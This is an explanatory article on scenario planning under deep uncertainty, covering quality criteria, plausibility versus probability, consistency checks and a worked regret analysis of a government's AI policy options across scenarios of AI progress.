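# Scenario sets and turning-point indicators for planning under divergent AI development paths

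## What a scenario set is and how it is judged

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a decision when nobody can confidently predict the conditions that will surround it. Planners describe a few contrasting futures, test their plans against each, and list the signs that would show which one is emerging. Military analysts, oil companies and city planners have worked this way for decades. Governments and research groups now apply the method to artificial intelligence (AI), where informed people disagree widely about how fast the technology will advance. The method's usefulness depends on the quality of the scenarios and signs, and practitioners have published many lists of quality criteria without agreeing on one.

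### The terms, on one example

Two sisters run a café opposite an office block. One insurance company rents the whole block, and its staff buy most of the café's lunches. The shop next door is vacant, and the sisters must decide by spring whether to sign a ten-year lease on it.

If one of the sisters says "we will sell between 110 and 130 lunches a day next year", she has made a forecast, a claim about what will happen, which she can later check against the till receipts. A scenario describes one way the future could go, and planners use it to test plans rather than to predict. In one scenario, the insurer lets its staff work from home and gives up most of its floors, and the café comes to depend on residents who drop in at weekends. The sisters don't have to expect this to happen. It only has to be plausible, which means that someone can give a credible causal route to it from the present,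 however likely or unlikely it is. The sisters can then ask how a ten-year lease would affect them in that world.

It would be a mistake to judge a scenario by whether it comes true, because even a story made of likely events can be unlikely to happen in full. *Scenario success criteria* (Bradfield, 2012), a doctoral thesis that reviews the scenario literature, repeats Linstone's calculation that a scenario of 20 events, each 90% likely, has a probability of 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12%. The calculation treats the events as independent. In a well-built scenario the events make one another more likely, so the true probability would usually be higher. But adding a detail can never raise the probability of the whole scenario, and planners need the details.

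A scenario set consists of several alternative scenarios built together. They differ on the critical uncertainties, which are factors that strongly affect the outcome and whose course is unknown. For the sisters, the insurer's presence is one. The price of coffee beans is just as hard to foresee, but it would hardly affect their decision about the lease. The rent rises in their present contract matter but are already known, and planners call such factors predetermined and include them in every scenario. Running the ten-year lease through each scenario to see where it fails is called a stress test.

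If the sisters agreed on a one-in-five chance that the insurer would leave, and on what they would earn in each case, they could work out the average return on the lease and would hardly need scenarios. Deep uncertainty means that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, on the model of how things work, or on how to value outcomes. One sister puts the chance at one in ten and the other at one in two, and neither has evidence that would persuade the other. They also disagree about whether weekend trade would grow if the offices emptied, and whether a bigger café that earns no more money but employs their cousin would be a success. A scenario set lets them compare plans without first settling these disagreements.

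The insurer's own lease has a break clause two years from now. Until then, it is sensible for the sisters to stay small and pay the landlord for an option on the shop next door, whether the insurer stays or goes. After that, they should expand if it stays and drop the option if it goes. The break date is a turning point, which is an event or period after which a single plan can no longer work for two scenarios in the set.

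An indicator, or signpost, is something observable whose value makes one scenario more likely relative to another. A letting agent's board offering two floors of the block is an indicator. Ice-cream sales in a hot July are not, because they would rise in every scenario. A trigger is a stated value of an indicator at which a specific review or action is due. For example, the sisters could agree to reopen talks with the landlord if weekday lunches stay under 80 for eight weeks. Unlike a turning point, which happens whether or not anyone is watching for it, a trigger is a commitment the sisters write down beforehand. It helps them only if it falls due early enough for them to act before the break date.

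### What the definitions have in common

People have complained since at least 1968 that nobody can say what a scenario is. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, tested this complaint by counting the words used in definitions. They searched a library of scholarly texts for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", got 405 passages, and kept the 77 that defined the term. They then sorted the 378 uses of the 26 most common words into groups. Words about the future appeared 100 times, and words about outside conditions, mostly beyond the planner's control, appeared 70 times. Words for possibility, plausibility and internal consistency also appeared 70 times, and words for a story or description appeared 59 times. Another 57 uses placed the scenario in a set, and 23 distinguished it from other scenarios.

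Spaniol and Rowland used these counts to define a scenario as a possible and plausible narrative about external forces in the future. It must also belong to a set of scenarios that planners have systematically prepared as meaningful alternatives to one another.

Everything about judging sets depends on that last clause, but it has the least support, with 80 uses, or 21%. Even that count is generous, because it includes "system", "element", "part" and "model", which need not refer to a set of scenarios, while "set", "several" and "number" account for only 27 uses. A better argument for the clause is that a planner with one scenario has nothing to compare it with and will tend to read it as a forecast. Bradfield treats it as self-evident that a single scenario defeats the purpose of offering a range of futures. He allows an exception for normative scenarios, which describe a future to aim for,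 and a single scenario is the norm in national policy work of that kind.

Spaniol and Rowland conclude that researchers in the field are not confused about its central term and should stop saying they are. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because their library came mainly from one school, known as intuitive logics, in which groups reason about causes and treat plausibility as the measure of rigour. A shared vocabulary can also cover different meanings. "Consistent" is among the most common words they found, yet Bradfield found authors using consistency both for the fit between a scenario's parts and for its fit with what the audience already believes, and a scenario could have one without the other.

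### Where the tests come from

Much of the disagreement over quality goes back to what the founders wanted scenarios for. Herman Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, from 1948 to 1961. According to one account that Spaniol and Rowland retell, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the word "scenario", which Hollywood had by then dropped in favour of "screenplay", and Kahn liked it because it emphasised storytelling more than forecasting. With Anthony Wiener, he later defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causal processes and points of decision. That definition already includes two of today's tests, that a scenario needs a causal route and that it has to bear on a choice. Kahn and Wiener also wanted two or three scenarios based on different world views, and warned against closely spaced variations around a midpoint.

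In France, Gaston Berger developed a separate approach, La Prospective, which Michel Godet later expanded. Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* describes La Prospective as based on preference, intuitive logics as based on plausibility, and a third family of methods as based on probability. These categories overlap in practice, since Bradfield counts La Prospective among the methods that attach probabilities to events. Still, the division explains why some criteria for judging scenarios suit one approach but not another. For example, a rule that all scenarios should look equally likely is of little use to someone asking what future a country should aim for.

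Pierre Wack ran scenario work at Royal Dutch Shell from 1971, two years before the oil shock, to 1982. He wanted scenarios to make managers question their own model of reality and change it when necessary. This is difficult because managers dismiss a scenario that strays too far from their beliefs and learn nothing from one that repeats them. Wack therefore included one scenario that carried current expectations forward alongside others that described very different worlds. He proposed judging the scenarios afterwards by which significant events they had left out and whether they had led to action.

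Shell and a consultancy, the Global Business Network, developed Wack's approach in practice and spread a simple method of crossing two uncertainties as axes to produce four scenarios. Bradfield calls its use ubiquitous. He says it ties the scenarios together and saves planners from having to decide how many to write, which is more a matter of convenience than of evidence.

### How planners build a set

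*The Current State of Scenario Development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) distinguishes scenario development, which means creating the stories, from scenario planning, which means the complete study around them. The usual sequence of work covers both. Bradfield describes most of this sequence, and the Dutch public health institute RIVM describes a similar one in its foresight handbook.

1. State the decision or issue, and fix the horizon year and the area. For the sisters, this is the lease, ten years and one street.
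2. List the driving forces that could affect the issue, usually by brainstorming.
3. Group related forces into clusters.
4. Rate each cluster for impact and for predictability. Those with high impact and low predictability are the critical uncertainties. Those with high impact and high predictability are predetermined.
5. Choose two critical uncertainties that do not move together, take the extremes of each, and cross them. The insurer stays or leaves; the council closes the street to cars or keeps it open.
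6. Write a story for each of the four corners. It should contain a picture of the horizon year, a reading of present events, and a consistent account of the path between them.
7. Name the scenarios. Kees van der Heijden, a leading practitioner of the Shell method, advises names of three words at most that users will remember.
8. Work out what the scenarios imply for the decision, what options they open, and which indicators to watch.

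Most of the criticism concerns the fourth and fifth steps. Reducing a long list to two axes takes a lot of subjective judgement, and participants can easily discard the forces they know least about. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt, who observed planners at work, reported that the choice of axes owed more to social negotiation than to deep analysis. It is also easy to miss that one axis depends on the other. If the council would close the street only because the offices had emptied, then "insurer stays, street closed" has no credible story behind it, and the sisters have only three scenarios instead of four.

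The eighth step gets less attention than it needs. *Strategic Foresight* (2021), a training manual from the Asian Productivity Organization (APO), covers implications, options and indicators in one section of about three pages, after separate sections on driving forces, building blocks, frameworks and storytelling. Planners who follow that order don't reach the indicators, which they need to know when to act, until time and patience are running out.

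### What the published lists ask for

Lists of criteria for judging scenarios have circulated for decades. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, observes that there is no consensus on them and that they often define their terms weakly. Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller say much the same of foresight in general. Still, Bradfield found in his review that three criteria kept reappearing, namely consistency, plausibility and relevance.

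In Van der Heijden's version, which comes from practice in companies, a scenario must be believable to a critical mass of senior managers, connect with their existing concerns, and bring some new thinking to the problem. Durance and Godet, of the French school, add importance and transparency to the common three, and concede that no list guarantees quality. Ian Wilson, another practitioner, asked in 1978 for scenarios that are rounded and do not depend on one striking event or date. He also wanted each scenario to have its own theme, so that users would see them all as equally likely.

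Later lists are longer. In *Designing Solutions for Uncertain Futures*, Gall, Vallet and colleagues (2023) take eight criteria from a later text by Wilson and a methods review by Kosow and Gaßner: consistency, usefulness to decisions, distinctness, simplicity, a defined range, transparency, comprehensibility and traceability. Kosow's own paper, though, defines only two, consistency and traceability. A scenario is traceable if an outsider can follow how it came about, which matters most to people who borrow scenarios, because they did not take part in writing them. In *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, Önkal and Dhami score completeness, plausibility, relevance, coherence and transparency. The newest list is in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, by Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025), who built it for crisis management by taking criteria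 from the foresight literature and adding creativity.

The table merges criteria that differ only in name and sorts them by what a planner must examine to apply them.

| Object of the test | Criterion | What it requires | Who names it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scenario | Plausibility | A credible causal route from the present | Van der Heijden; Durance and Godet; Gall and colleagues; Önkal and Dhami |
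| Single scenario | Internal consistency, coherence | Parts that can hold together | Durance and Godet; Wilson, Kosow and Gaßner; Kosow; Önkal and Dhami |
| Single scenario | Relevance, decision utility | A bearing on the user's choice | Van der Heijden; Durance and Godet; Wilson, Kosow and Gaßner; Gall and colleagues; Önkal and Dhami |
| Single scenario | Transparency, traceability | A record that outsiders can follow | Durance and Godet; Wilson, Kosow and Gaßner; Kosow; Önkal and Dhami |
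| Single scenario | Novelty, creativity | Something the user had not considered | Van der Heijden; Curnin and colleagues |
| Single scenario | Completeness | Coverage of the factors that matter | Gall and colleagues; Önkal and Dhami |
| Set | Distinctness and range | Scenarios that differ and span the uncertainty | Wilson, Kosow and Gaßner |
| Set | Simplicity, comprehensibility | Users who can grasp the scenarios and tell them apart | Wilson, Kosow and Gaßner |
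| Set | Manageable number | Few enough scenarios to work with | Gall and colleagues |
| Set | Equal standing | No scenario that looks like the expected one | Van der Heijden; Wilson |
| Indicators | Observable, discriminating, early | A sign that differs between scenarios and appears before the turning point | None of these |

The most common tests judge each scenario on its own, and these are also the ones that researchers measure. Scenarios can therefore score well individually and still make a poor set. *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility* (2022) reports an experiment that illustrates this problem. The researchers trained participants in a technique from intelligence analysis and asked what might follow within six months if Turkey barred Syrian refugees from entering. They scored each scenario on the same five criteria that Önkal and Dhami use, and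 scenarios met the coherence criterion most often. On average participants wrote three scenarios, which amounted to a baseline, a best case and a worst case. Wilson had warned against this pattern because users of a low, a medium and a high scenario tend to plan for the middle one.

The requirements in the bottom row follow from the definitions of indicator and turning point. The sisters could write four excellent stories and satisfy every other row of the table, but still not learn that the insurer was leaving until it was already moving out.

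### Whether anyone has validated the lists

Most of the older criteria are based on experience. Bradfield describes the literature they come from as largely anecdotal, written by practitioners for practitioners, with few empirical studies to support its claims. The advice may still be right, but agreement between lists of these criteria is weak evidence for it, because the practitioners who wrote them read one another's work and often belonged to the same tradition.

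Gall and colleagues consulted users, adding 13 criteria from six interviews and a workshop to 11 from the literature. They marked each criterion as applying to one scenario or to the whole set. In the workshop, six academics split into two groups, one playing a local authority and the other a ride-hailing company, and each group ranked four published scenario sets on the future of transport. The local authority group ranked the French government's set second, while the company group ranked it last. The company group's favourite, a set by the consultancy Carbone 4, came third with the local authority group. The rankings differed partly because some of the sets contained nothing about ride-hailing. Six people playing roles are weak evidence, and the researchers call for larger tests. Even so, the result suggests that relevance should not be scored without naming the user.

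Curnin and colleagues checked whether scholars and practitioners who apply the method to the same scenario reach similar scores. This is an advance on criteria that each reader interprets afresh. Agreement between raters shows that the scale measures something stable, but not that planners with high-scoring scenarios make better decisions than planners with low-scoring ones. Kosow applied her two criteria to two case studies and found them workable for academic assessment, but says that their relation to practical usefulness needs more research.

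The criteria also conflict with one another. A scenario that covers everything becomes unreadable, and one that surprises its audience is harder for them to believe. Bradfield reports that nobody had investigated these trade-offs, so a planner who adds up scores has no basis for weighting the criteria. He also cites Vlek and Otten, who observed that people have made good decisions using scenarios that failed the basic tests and bad decisions using scenarios that passed.

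A direct test would compare the decisions that follow from good and bad scenario sets. Gall and colleagues discuss a book on scenario planning for cities by Goodspeed, who holds that influence on decisions should be the main standard. Their discussion also explains why so few people have applied it. Scenarios look years ahead, and by the time the results are known, too much else has changed for anyone to say what the scenarios contributed. Consultants do much of the work for companies that keep it confidential. In public bodies, the staff who took part have often changed jobs before anyone could ask them what they learned.

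## Plausibility and internal consistency

Most lists of scenario criteria include plausibility, which many readers take to mean "fairly probable". Planners who read it that way discard useful scenarios for being unlikely, or trust vivid ones too much.

### Possible, plausible, probable and preferred

A future is possible if nothing we know rules it out. A sinkhole could open under the office block opposite the sisters' café, but nobody can point to old mine workings or a leaking water main that would cause one. A future is plausible if we can also point to something that could bring it about. The insurer's departure is plausible because the company has a break clause, staff who like working from home, and a large rent bill. A future is probable if it is likely to happen, and the insurer may well be more likely to stay than to go. A preferred future is one that somebody wants. The sisters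 would like the council to close the street to cars, but that doesn't make the closure more plausible.

*Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022) distinguishes exploratory scenarios, which describe what can happen, from forecasts, which describe what is most likely to happen, and normative scenarios, which describe how to reach a target. A set that mixes the three is hard to use because readers cannot tell whether a given scenario is a warning, a prediction or a goal.

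Two standards for a scenario's causal route leave room for judgement about how much evidence is enough. The futurist Roy Amara, quoted by Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller in *The topical collection on quality criteria for futures research* (2015), wanted planners to demonstrate plausible links between available information and the outcome, but added that plausibility does not mean predictability. Wiek and colleagues, in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013), ask for enough evidence to consider a scenario "occurrable", and illustrate their approach with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. Planners can at least make their judgement open to challenge by writing down each link with its evidence and asking a sceptic to attack the weakest.

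### Why a plausible story can be very improbable

A story can be unlikely even if a reader agrees that each step is likely. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given that all the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is 0.8 to the power 10, or about 11%. Unlike Linstone's calculation, this one doesn't treat the events as independent, because each 80% already takes the earlier steps into account.

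Adding steps to a scenario lowers its probability but need not make it less plausible. In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire bases the use of plausibility on the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who graded outcomes by how much they would surprise us. In Shackle's scheme, a chain of events is as surprising as its most surprising link, so ten unsurprising steps make an unsurprising story. The scheme also suits a set of scenarios because several rival futures can be equally unsurprising, whereas their probabilities have to share a total of 100%. But a story of two steps and a story of fifty can be equally surprising, so the measure gives little help in deciding how much to spend on protection against each.

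The 11% applies to one exact path. Suppose that path ends with the insurer giving up its floors before the break date, and four other paths end the same way. If each is as likely as the first and no two can happen together, the probability that the insurer leaves is about 54%. The sisters' lease depends on the floors being empty, regardless of whether the finance director resigned in March or May.

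Planners can therefore treat a scenario as a class of similar paths, with the written story as one example. Writers can prevent confusion by saying which statements define the scenario and which only illustrate it. A detail belongs in the definition if changing it would change how a plan performs. The class can also be too wide. For example, "Trade gets worse" covers so many paths that the sisters could not test a lease against it.

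### Why a good story feels likely

People often judge a detailed story more probable than an outcome it includes. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) named this error the conjunction fallacy, because it breaks the rule that P(A and B) can never exceed P(B).

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had worried about discrimination as a student. They were asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first because it includes it. Statistical training reduced the error but did not eliminate it. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made it when they rated the two statements on a scale.

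Tversky and Kahneman then tried short scenarios. In April 1982 they asked 245 students for the probability of events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the flood caused by an earthquake.

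That July they repeated the exercise with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance of a complete suspension of relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations at 0.47%. The respondents had picked from a nine-point scale with neighbouring points at 0.1% and 0.5%, so the two estimates differ by only about one step. Even so, the combined event received the higher estimate, though it cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. Many of these forecasters had used scenarios in their work.

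Critics have suggested that people answer a different question from the one the experimenters meant to ask. Someone who sees both statements may read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". That cannot explain the Istanbul result because, as *Conjunction Fallacy* notes, each group saw only one statement. Critics also suggest that people take "probable" to mean something closer to "believable", and the error does become much rarer when experimenters ask about numbers of people instead of probabilities. This may explain part of the Linda result, but it is less convincing for professional forecasters who gave percentages. Either way, a planner who asks colleagues how probable a scenario is may get an answer about how plausible it is.

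A causal link between the details seems to contribute directly to the error. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a Mr F had been picked at random from a health survey of men. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55, and 58% wrongly chose the second. When the researchers instead gave the age to an unrelated Mr G, which broke the link between age and heart attack, the error rate fell to 29%.

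A good causal route makes a scenario plausible, but the better the route, the more readers may overestimate the scenario's probability. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warned against using them as the main tool for estimating probabilities, partly because stories are biased towards outcomes that come about through a series of likely steps. The success of a careful plan, for example, makes a good story, but the plan can fail in many ways that each look unlikely.

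Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasts, found a related problem in whole sets of scenarios. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results on Econlib (2006). Tetlock asked political experts to imagine many ways Canada might break up. The probabilities they gave to the different outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise and 158% on average afterwards. The experts had given more weight to each possibility they imagined without taking enough away from the others.

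Rescaling the numbers would not correct the error. Suppose an expert starts with an 80% chance that Canada stays united and a 20% chance that it breaks up. After picturing several kinds of break-up, the expert raises their combined chance to 78% but leaves unity at 80%. Dividing both figures by 1.58 makes them add up to 100% again, but it leaves the chance of a break-up at about 49%.

According to Econlib, the exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their estimates for events that did not happen. This is weaker evidence than the probabilities that add up to 158%, which are wrong whatever happens later. An unlikely event can deserve a higher estimate and still not occur, and Tetlock tested only two topics. The exercise most affected "foxes" who specialised in the topic. Foxes, in Tetlock's terms, are open-minded thinkers who usually forecast better than "hedgehogs",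 who reason from one big theory. Scenario teams would want to recruit these open-minded specialists.

### Checking that the parts fit

A causal route can fail because its parts contradict one another. Planners can check for this more systematically than they can check overall plausibility. In one method, morphological analysis, they list the uncertain factors, give each a few possible values, and form every combination of one value per factor. They then remove the combinations whose values cannot all be true together. The sisters might list five factors with two values each.

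| Factor | One value | Other value |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Stays | Leaves |
| Weekday footfall | High | Low |
| Street | Open to cars | Closed to cars |
| Customer parking on the street | Kept | Removed |
| Chain café nearby | Opens | Does not open |

Five factors with two values each give 32 combinations. The sisters decide that "insurer leaves" cannot go with "high weekday footfall". This pair appears in 8 combinations, one for each setting of the other three factors, so removing them leaves 24. They also decide that "closed to cars" cannot go with "parking kept". This pair also appears in 8 of the original combinations, but 2 of those have already been removed, so removing the other 6 leaves 18. As a check, each of the two restricted pairs of factors has three permitted combinations and the chain café has two values, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

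The overlap depends on which factors the rules share. If the second pair the sisters ruled out had been "insurer leaves" with "chain café opens", they would have removed only 4 more combinations and kept 20.

One of the two rules in the example is safer than the other. Customers cannot park on a street that is closed to cars, but a college might take over the insurer's floors and keep the pavement busy at lunchtime. The sisters ruled out high footfall on a guess, and this discarded a quarter of their combinations. Seeve and Vilkkumaa make this objection to methods that reject a combination because of a single pair, since such methods can discard an interesting future because somebody thought two of its parts looked odd together.

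A consistency matrix lists every value along both sides of a grid, and experts score how well each pair fits on a scale, for example from "impossible together" to "each supports the other". A combination's score can be the sum of its pairs' scores, and planners keep the combinations that score highest. The sisters would need to fill in 40 cells, four for each of the ten pairs of factors. Planners judge pairs because there are far fewer of them than combinations. Ten factors of four values each produce more than a million combinations but only 720 pairs. Seeve and Vilkkumaa wrote algorithms to search lists of combinations that long, and used their method to build scenarios for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization.

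Checking only pairs can miss conflicts that involve three things at once. A council may be able to afford any two of a tram line, a new school and a tax cut, but not all three, so every pair passes the test even though the full combination is impossible. Adding up scores is risky in a different way, because several good fits can hide one flat contradiction. It seems sensible to forbid only the pairs that cannot coexist and to score the rest. Planners then still have to choose a few of the surviving combinations to write up as stories. The UK government's team filtered combinations in a similar way for its AI scenarios.

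A consistency matrix records whether two developments can coexist, but not whether one causes the other. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed cross-impact balance, which also records the direction of influence. Kosow explains that it uses qualitative judgements about how developments influence one another. Experts rate how strongly each value of one factor promotes or hinders each value of another, often from −3 to +3. For each combination of values, planners add up the influences on each possible value of every factor. The combination is consistent if every factor's chosen value has the highest total for that factor or ties for it.

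Suppose the sisters want to check a future in which the insurer has left, footfall is low, and a chain café opens. They rate the influences on the chain as follows.

| Influence on the chain café | Opens | Does not open |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer has left | −1 | +1 |
| Weekday footfall is low | −2 | +2 |
| Total | −3 | +3 |

A chain might open after the insurer has left, and it might open on a quiet street, so neither pair is impossible. But both conditions discourage the chain from opening, and together they strongly favour it staying away, so the combination fails. If the sisters change the chain's value to "does not open", that part of the scenario passes, and they then check the influences on the insurer and on footfall in the same way.

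Older cross-impact methods use probabilities instead. Experts estimate how likely each value is on its own and how likely it becomes if another occurs, and planners combine these estimates into a probability for each complete combination. Seeve and Vilkkumaa point out that this leads planners towards the most likely futures, but exploratory work also needs some unlikely ones.

Published scenarios sometimes fail these checks. Kosow cites Schweizer and Kriegler's reconstruction of the storylines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) emissions scenarios. The storylines varied widely in internal consistency, and the set left out several fully consistent combinations. The computer models that accompany such storylines may not fix these problems, because they can check only the parts of a story that they represent.

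Kosow describes an objection from some researchers who study large social transitions. They think the search for consistency goes too far, because inconsistencies are often where change begins. In the café example, the chain could have signed its lease a year before the insurer left and then be unable to get out of it. For a few years, "insurer gone, footfall low, chain open" would be the real situation even though it failed the balance test, and the sisters' business could fail in those years. A consistency check is therefore better suited to a settled picture of the horizon year than to the path towards it.

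Researchers also disagree about what passing a consistency check shows about a scenario. Seeve and Vilkkumaa report the view of Wiek and colleagues that a consistent combination is plausible if each of its parts is plausible alone. Kosow treats consistency as necessary for plausibility but not sufficient. If plausibility requires a causal route from the present, Kosow's position is stronger, because the parts of a future ten years away may fit together perfectly without anyone being able to say how the world would get there.

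### Whether to attach probabilities

Planners have disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to plausible and consistent scenarios. Shell refused to do so in the 1970s and 1980s, on the grounds that probabilities assume a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, which nobody can write for the distant future. Climate researchers had the same argument in public, and it had practical consequences.

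In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, and deliberately gave none of them a probability. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* in 2001. The IPCC was by then projecting warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100, and Schneider argued that policymakers could not judge the danger without knowing how likely the upper part of that range was. He argued that if the experts didn't assign probabilities, users who knew less about the subject would supply their own, perhaps by treating all the scenarios as equally likely.

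Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that natural scientists can often estimate probabilities from repeated measurements, but there is only one twenty-first century, and its emissions depend on choices that people have yet to make. The scenarios were not independent samples from anything that could be counted. They thought probabilities would have hidden deep uncertainty behind expert opinion. Kuusi adds, in the editorial with Cuhls and Steinmüller, that astronomers can predict the movements of planets because planets do not learn, whereas people can change even habits they have always followed, and may do so because they have read the scenarios.

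This reply is a good argument against claiming to have measured a probability, but a less convincing one against stating a judgement and labelling it as such, which is what Schneider wanted. Both sides also have to specify what the probability refers to, because an exact emissions curve for a century has a probability close to zero, while a range of emissions or a class of similar paths can have one worth discussing.

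Experts gave no probabilities for a later scenario, RCP8.5, a path of rising greenhouse gas concentrations named after the extra 8.5 watts per square metre of heating it reaches by 2100. Its developers placed it at the high end of the range, but many studies presented it as "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop presenting it that way, because it assumed a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which had become increasingly implausible. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that year that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1% of RCP8.5, so it was still useful for the decades up to 2050. The IPCC's 2021 report rated the likelihood of such high-emission scenarios as low.

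Much of this supports Schneider, since leaving out the probabilities had not stopped people from reading a high-end scenario as a forecast. But the case also shows that a scenario can become less plausible over time. The coal route had looked more credible before solar and wind power became cheap, and a probability assigned then would have needed revising too. Hausfather and Peters's criticism of that route also does not automatically apply to every path to the same amount of warming. For example, if warming causes forests and thawing soils to release more carbon than expected, concentrations could rise further than human emissions alone would suggest.

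Some researchers doubt that scenario planners have to choose between plausibility and probability. In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014), Ramírez and Selin tentatively propose softening the distinction, which planners had accepted for decades but which the two researchers consider partly unproductive. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021), Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining plausible futures with judgements of how likely they are, although Tetlock had previously documented how scenarios distort such judgements.

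One way to limit the distortion is to estimate probabilities separately from the stories. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* summarises a paper by RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus that combines scenario planning with forecasts from large groups of people, who answer narrow, carefully defined questions. The sisters could similarly ask several people who know the area how likely the insurer is to use its break clause, before anyone has read the scenarios. The answers would help them judge the likelihood of a whole class of futures, and they could then use the stories to test the lease.

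### When the future looks implausible from here

The strongest objection to the plausibility test is that people's judgments of plausibility depend on their own perspective. If they treat the unfamiliar as implausible, they may exclude the surprise that later matters most. Before 2020, British pandemic planners concentrated on influenza and did not foresee a new virus that people without symptoms would spread on a large scale. Isolating people who are ill works much less well against such a virus. The public inquiry into the UK's response concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

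Supporters of the test can reply that it requires a causal route, which a future can have without resembling anything the planners remember. In 2019 the parts of such a route were known. Coronaviruses had passed from animals to people and caused deadly outbreaks of SARS and MERS. Other coronaviruses circulated as colds, and doctors had long known that polio spreads mostly through people who show no symptoms. A planner could have combined these facts into a scenario without claiming that it was likely. If the planners rejected it because it did not look like the last few pandemics, they were judging whether it was familiar rather than whether it had a causal route.

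The route to an event is easier to trace after it has happened. In 2019, the same plausibility standard would have admitted many hypothetical diseases, too many for any health ministry to plan for each separately. It therefore helps to treat a scenario as a class of events. For example, "a respiratory infection that spreads before symptoms appear" covers many viruses, and planners can test their isolation policy against it without guessing which one will emerge.

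The reply does not cover every surprise. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, note that some events arrive without apparent evidence beforehand. Nobody can trace a causal route to an event whose causes are unknown, so a plausibility test will exclude it however fairly people apply it. Wright and colleagues recommend strategies with some slack, such as spare resources for unforeseen demand and contracts with exit clauses. For the sisters, that would mean asking for a break clause in their ten-year lease, even if they would have no reason to use it in any of their scenarios.

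## Decision relevance

A scenario is decision-relevant if adding it to the set can change which option the planner prefers or how the planner would design that option. A plausible and consistent scenario can still be of no use to a planner. Relevance also depends on the decision, so a scenario in which coffee prices double is not relevant to the sisters' lease but might be relevant when they negotiate with a supplier.

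RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends linking forecasts to strategic choices and using them to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single estimate.

### A worked example

Suppose a government must set its AI policy for the next five years. It can wait, build capacity by hiring engineers who can test AI systems, or license strictly, so that no company may release a powerful system without permission. Officials write four scenarios. In the first three, AI progress stalls, continues at its present pace, or accelerates. In the fourth, progress stalls but developers publish their best systems as open models, which anyone can download and run. The officials then score each option in each scenario from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). The scores here are invented.

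| Scenario | Wait | Build capacity | License strictly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Progress continues | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Progress accelerates | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Progress stalls, with open models | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Each option is the best one in at least one scenario, so the officials need a way to compare them across the whole set. One way is to calculate regret, which is how much worse an option does in a scenario than the best option would have done:

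regret = best score in the scenario − the option's score in the scenario

If progress accelerates, licensing scores 9 and waiting scores 1, so a government that had waited would have a regret of 8.

| Option | Stalls | Continues | Accelerates | Stalls, open models | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Build capacity | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| License strictly | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

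A cautious government could pick the option with the smallest worst regret, which is Build capacity. It could also pick the option with the highest worst score, a rule that *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of such rules for climate economics, describes as often too conservative. The choice of rule makes no difference in this example, because Build capacity also has the highest worst score (5, against 1 for waiting and 2 for licensing) and the highest average.

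The officials can now test whether each scenario is relevant to this decision by leaving it out. Without the fourth, the open-models scenario, the worst regrets are still 8 for waiting, 3 for building capacity and 6 for licensing, so the choice stays the same and the scenario is not relevant. Without the third, "Progress accelerates", the worst regret for waiting falls to 2 while the other two stay the same. The choice then switches to Wait, so this scenario is relevant.

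The officials should remove one scenario at a time and test the rest again after each removal, because two scenarios that make no difference individually can change the choice if both are removed. Licensing has a regret of 6 in both "progress stalls" and the open-models scenario, so leaving out either one keeps the choice at Build capacity. If they left out both, licensing would become the choice, with a worst regret of 2.

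The result also depends on the scores. The fourth scenario would affect the choice if Build capacity scored less than 2 in it instead of 5. Officials who disagree about the scores can repeat the test with each person's numbers, and drop the scenario only if it never changes the choice.

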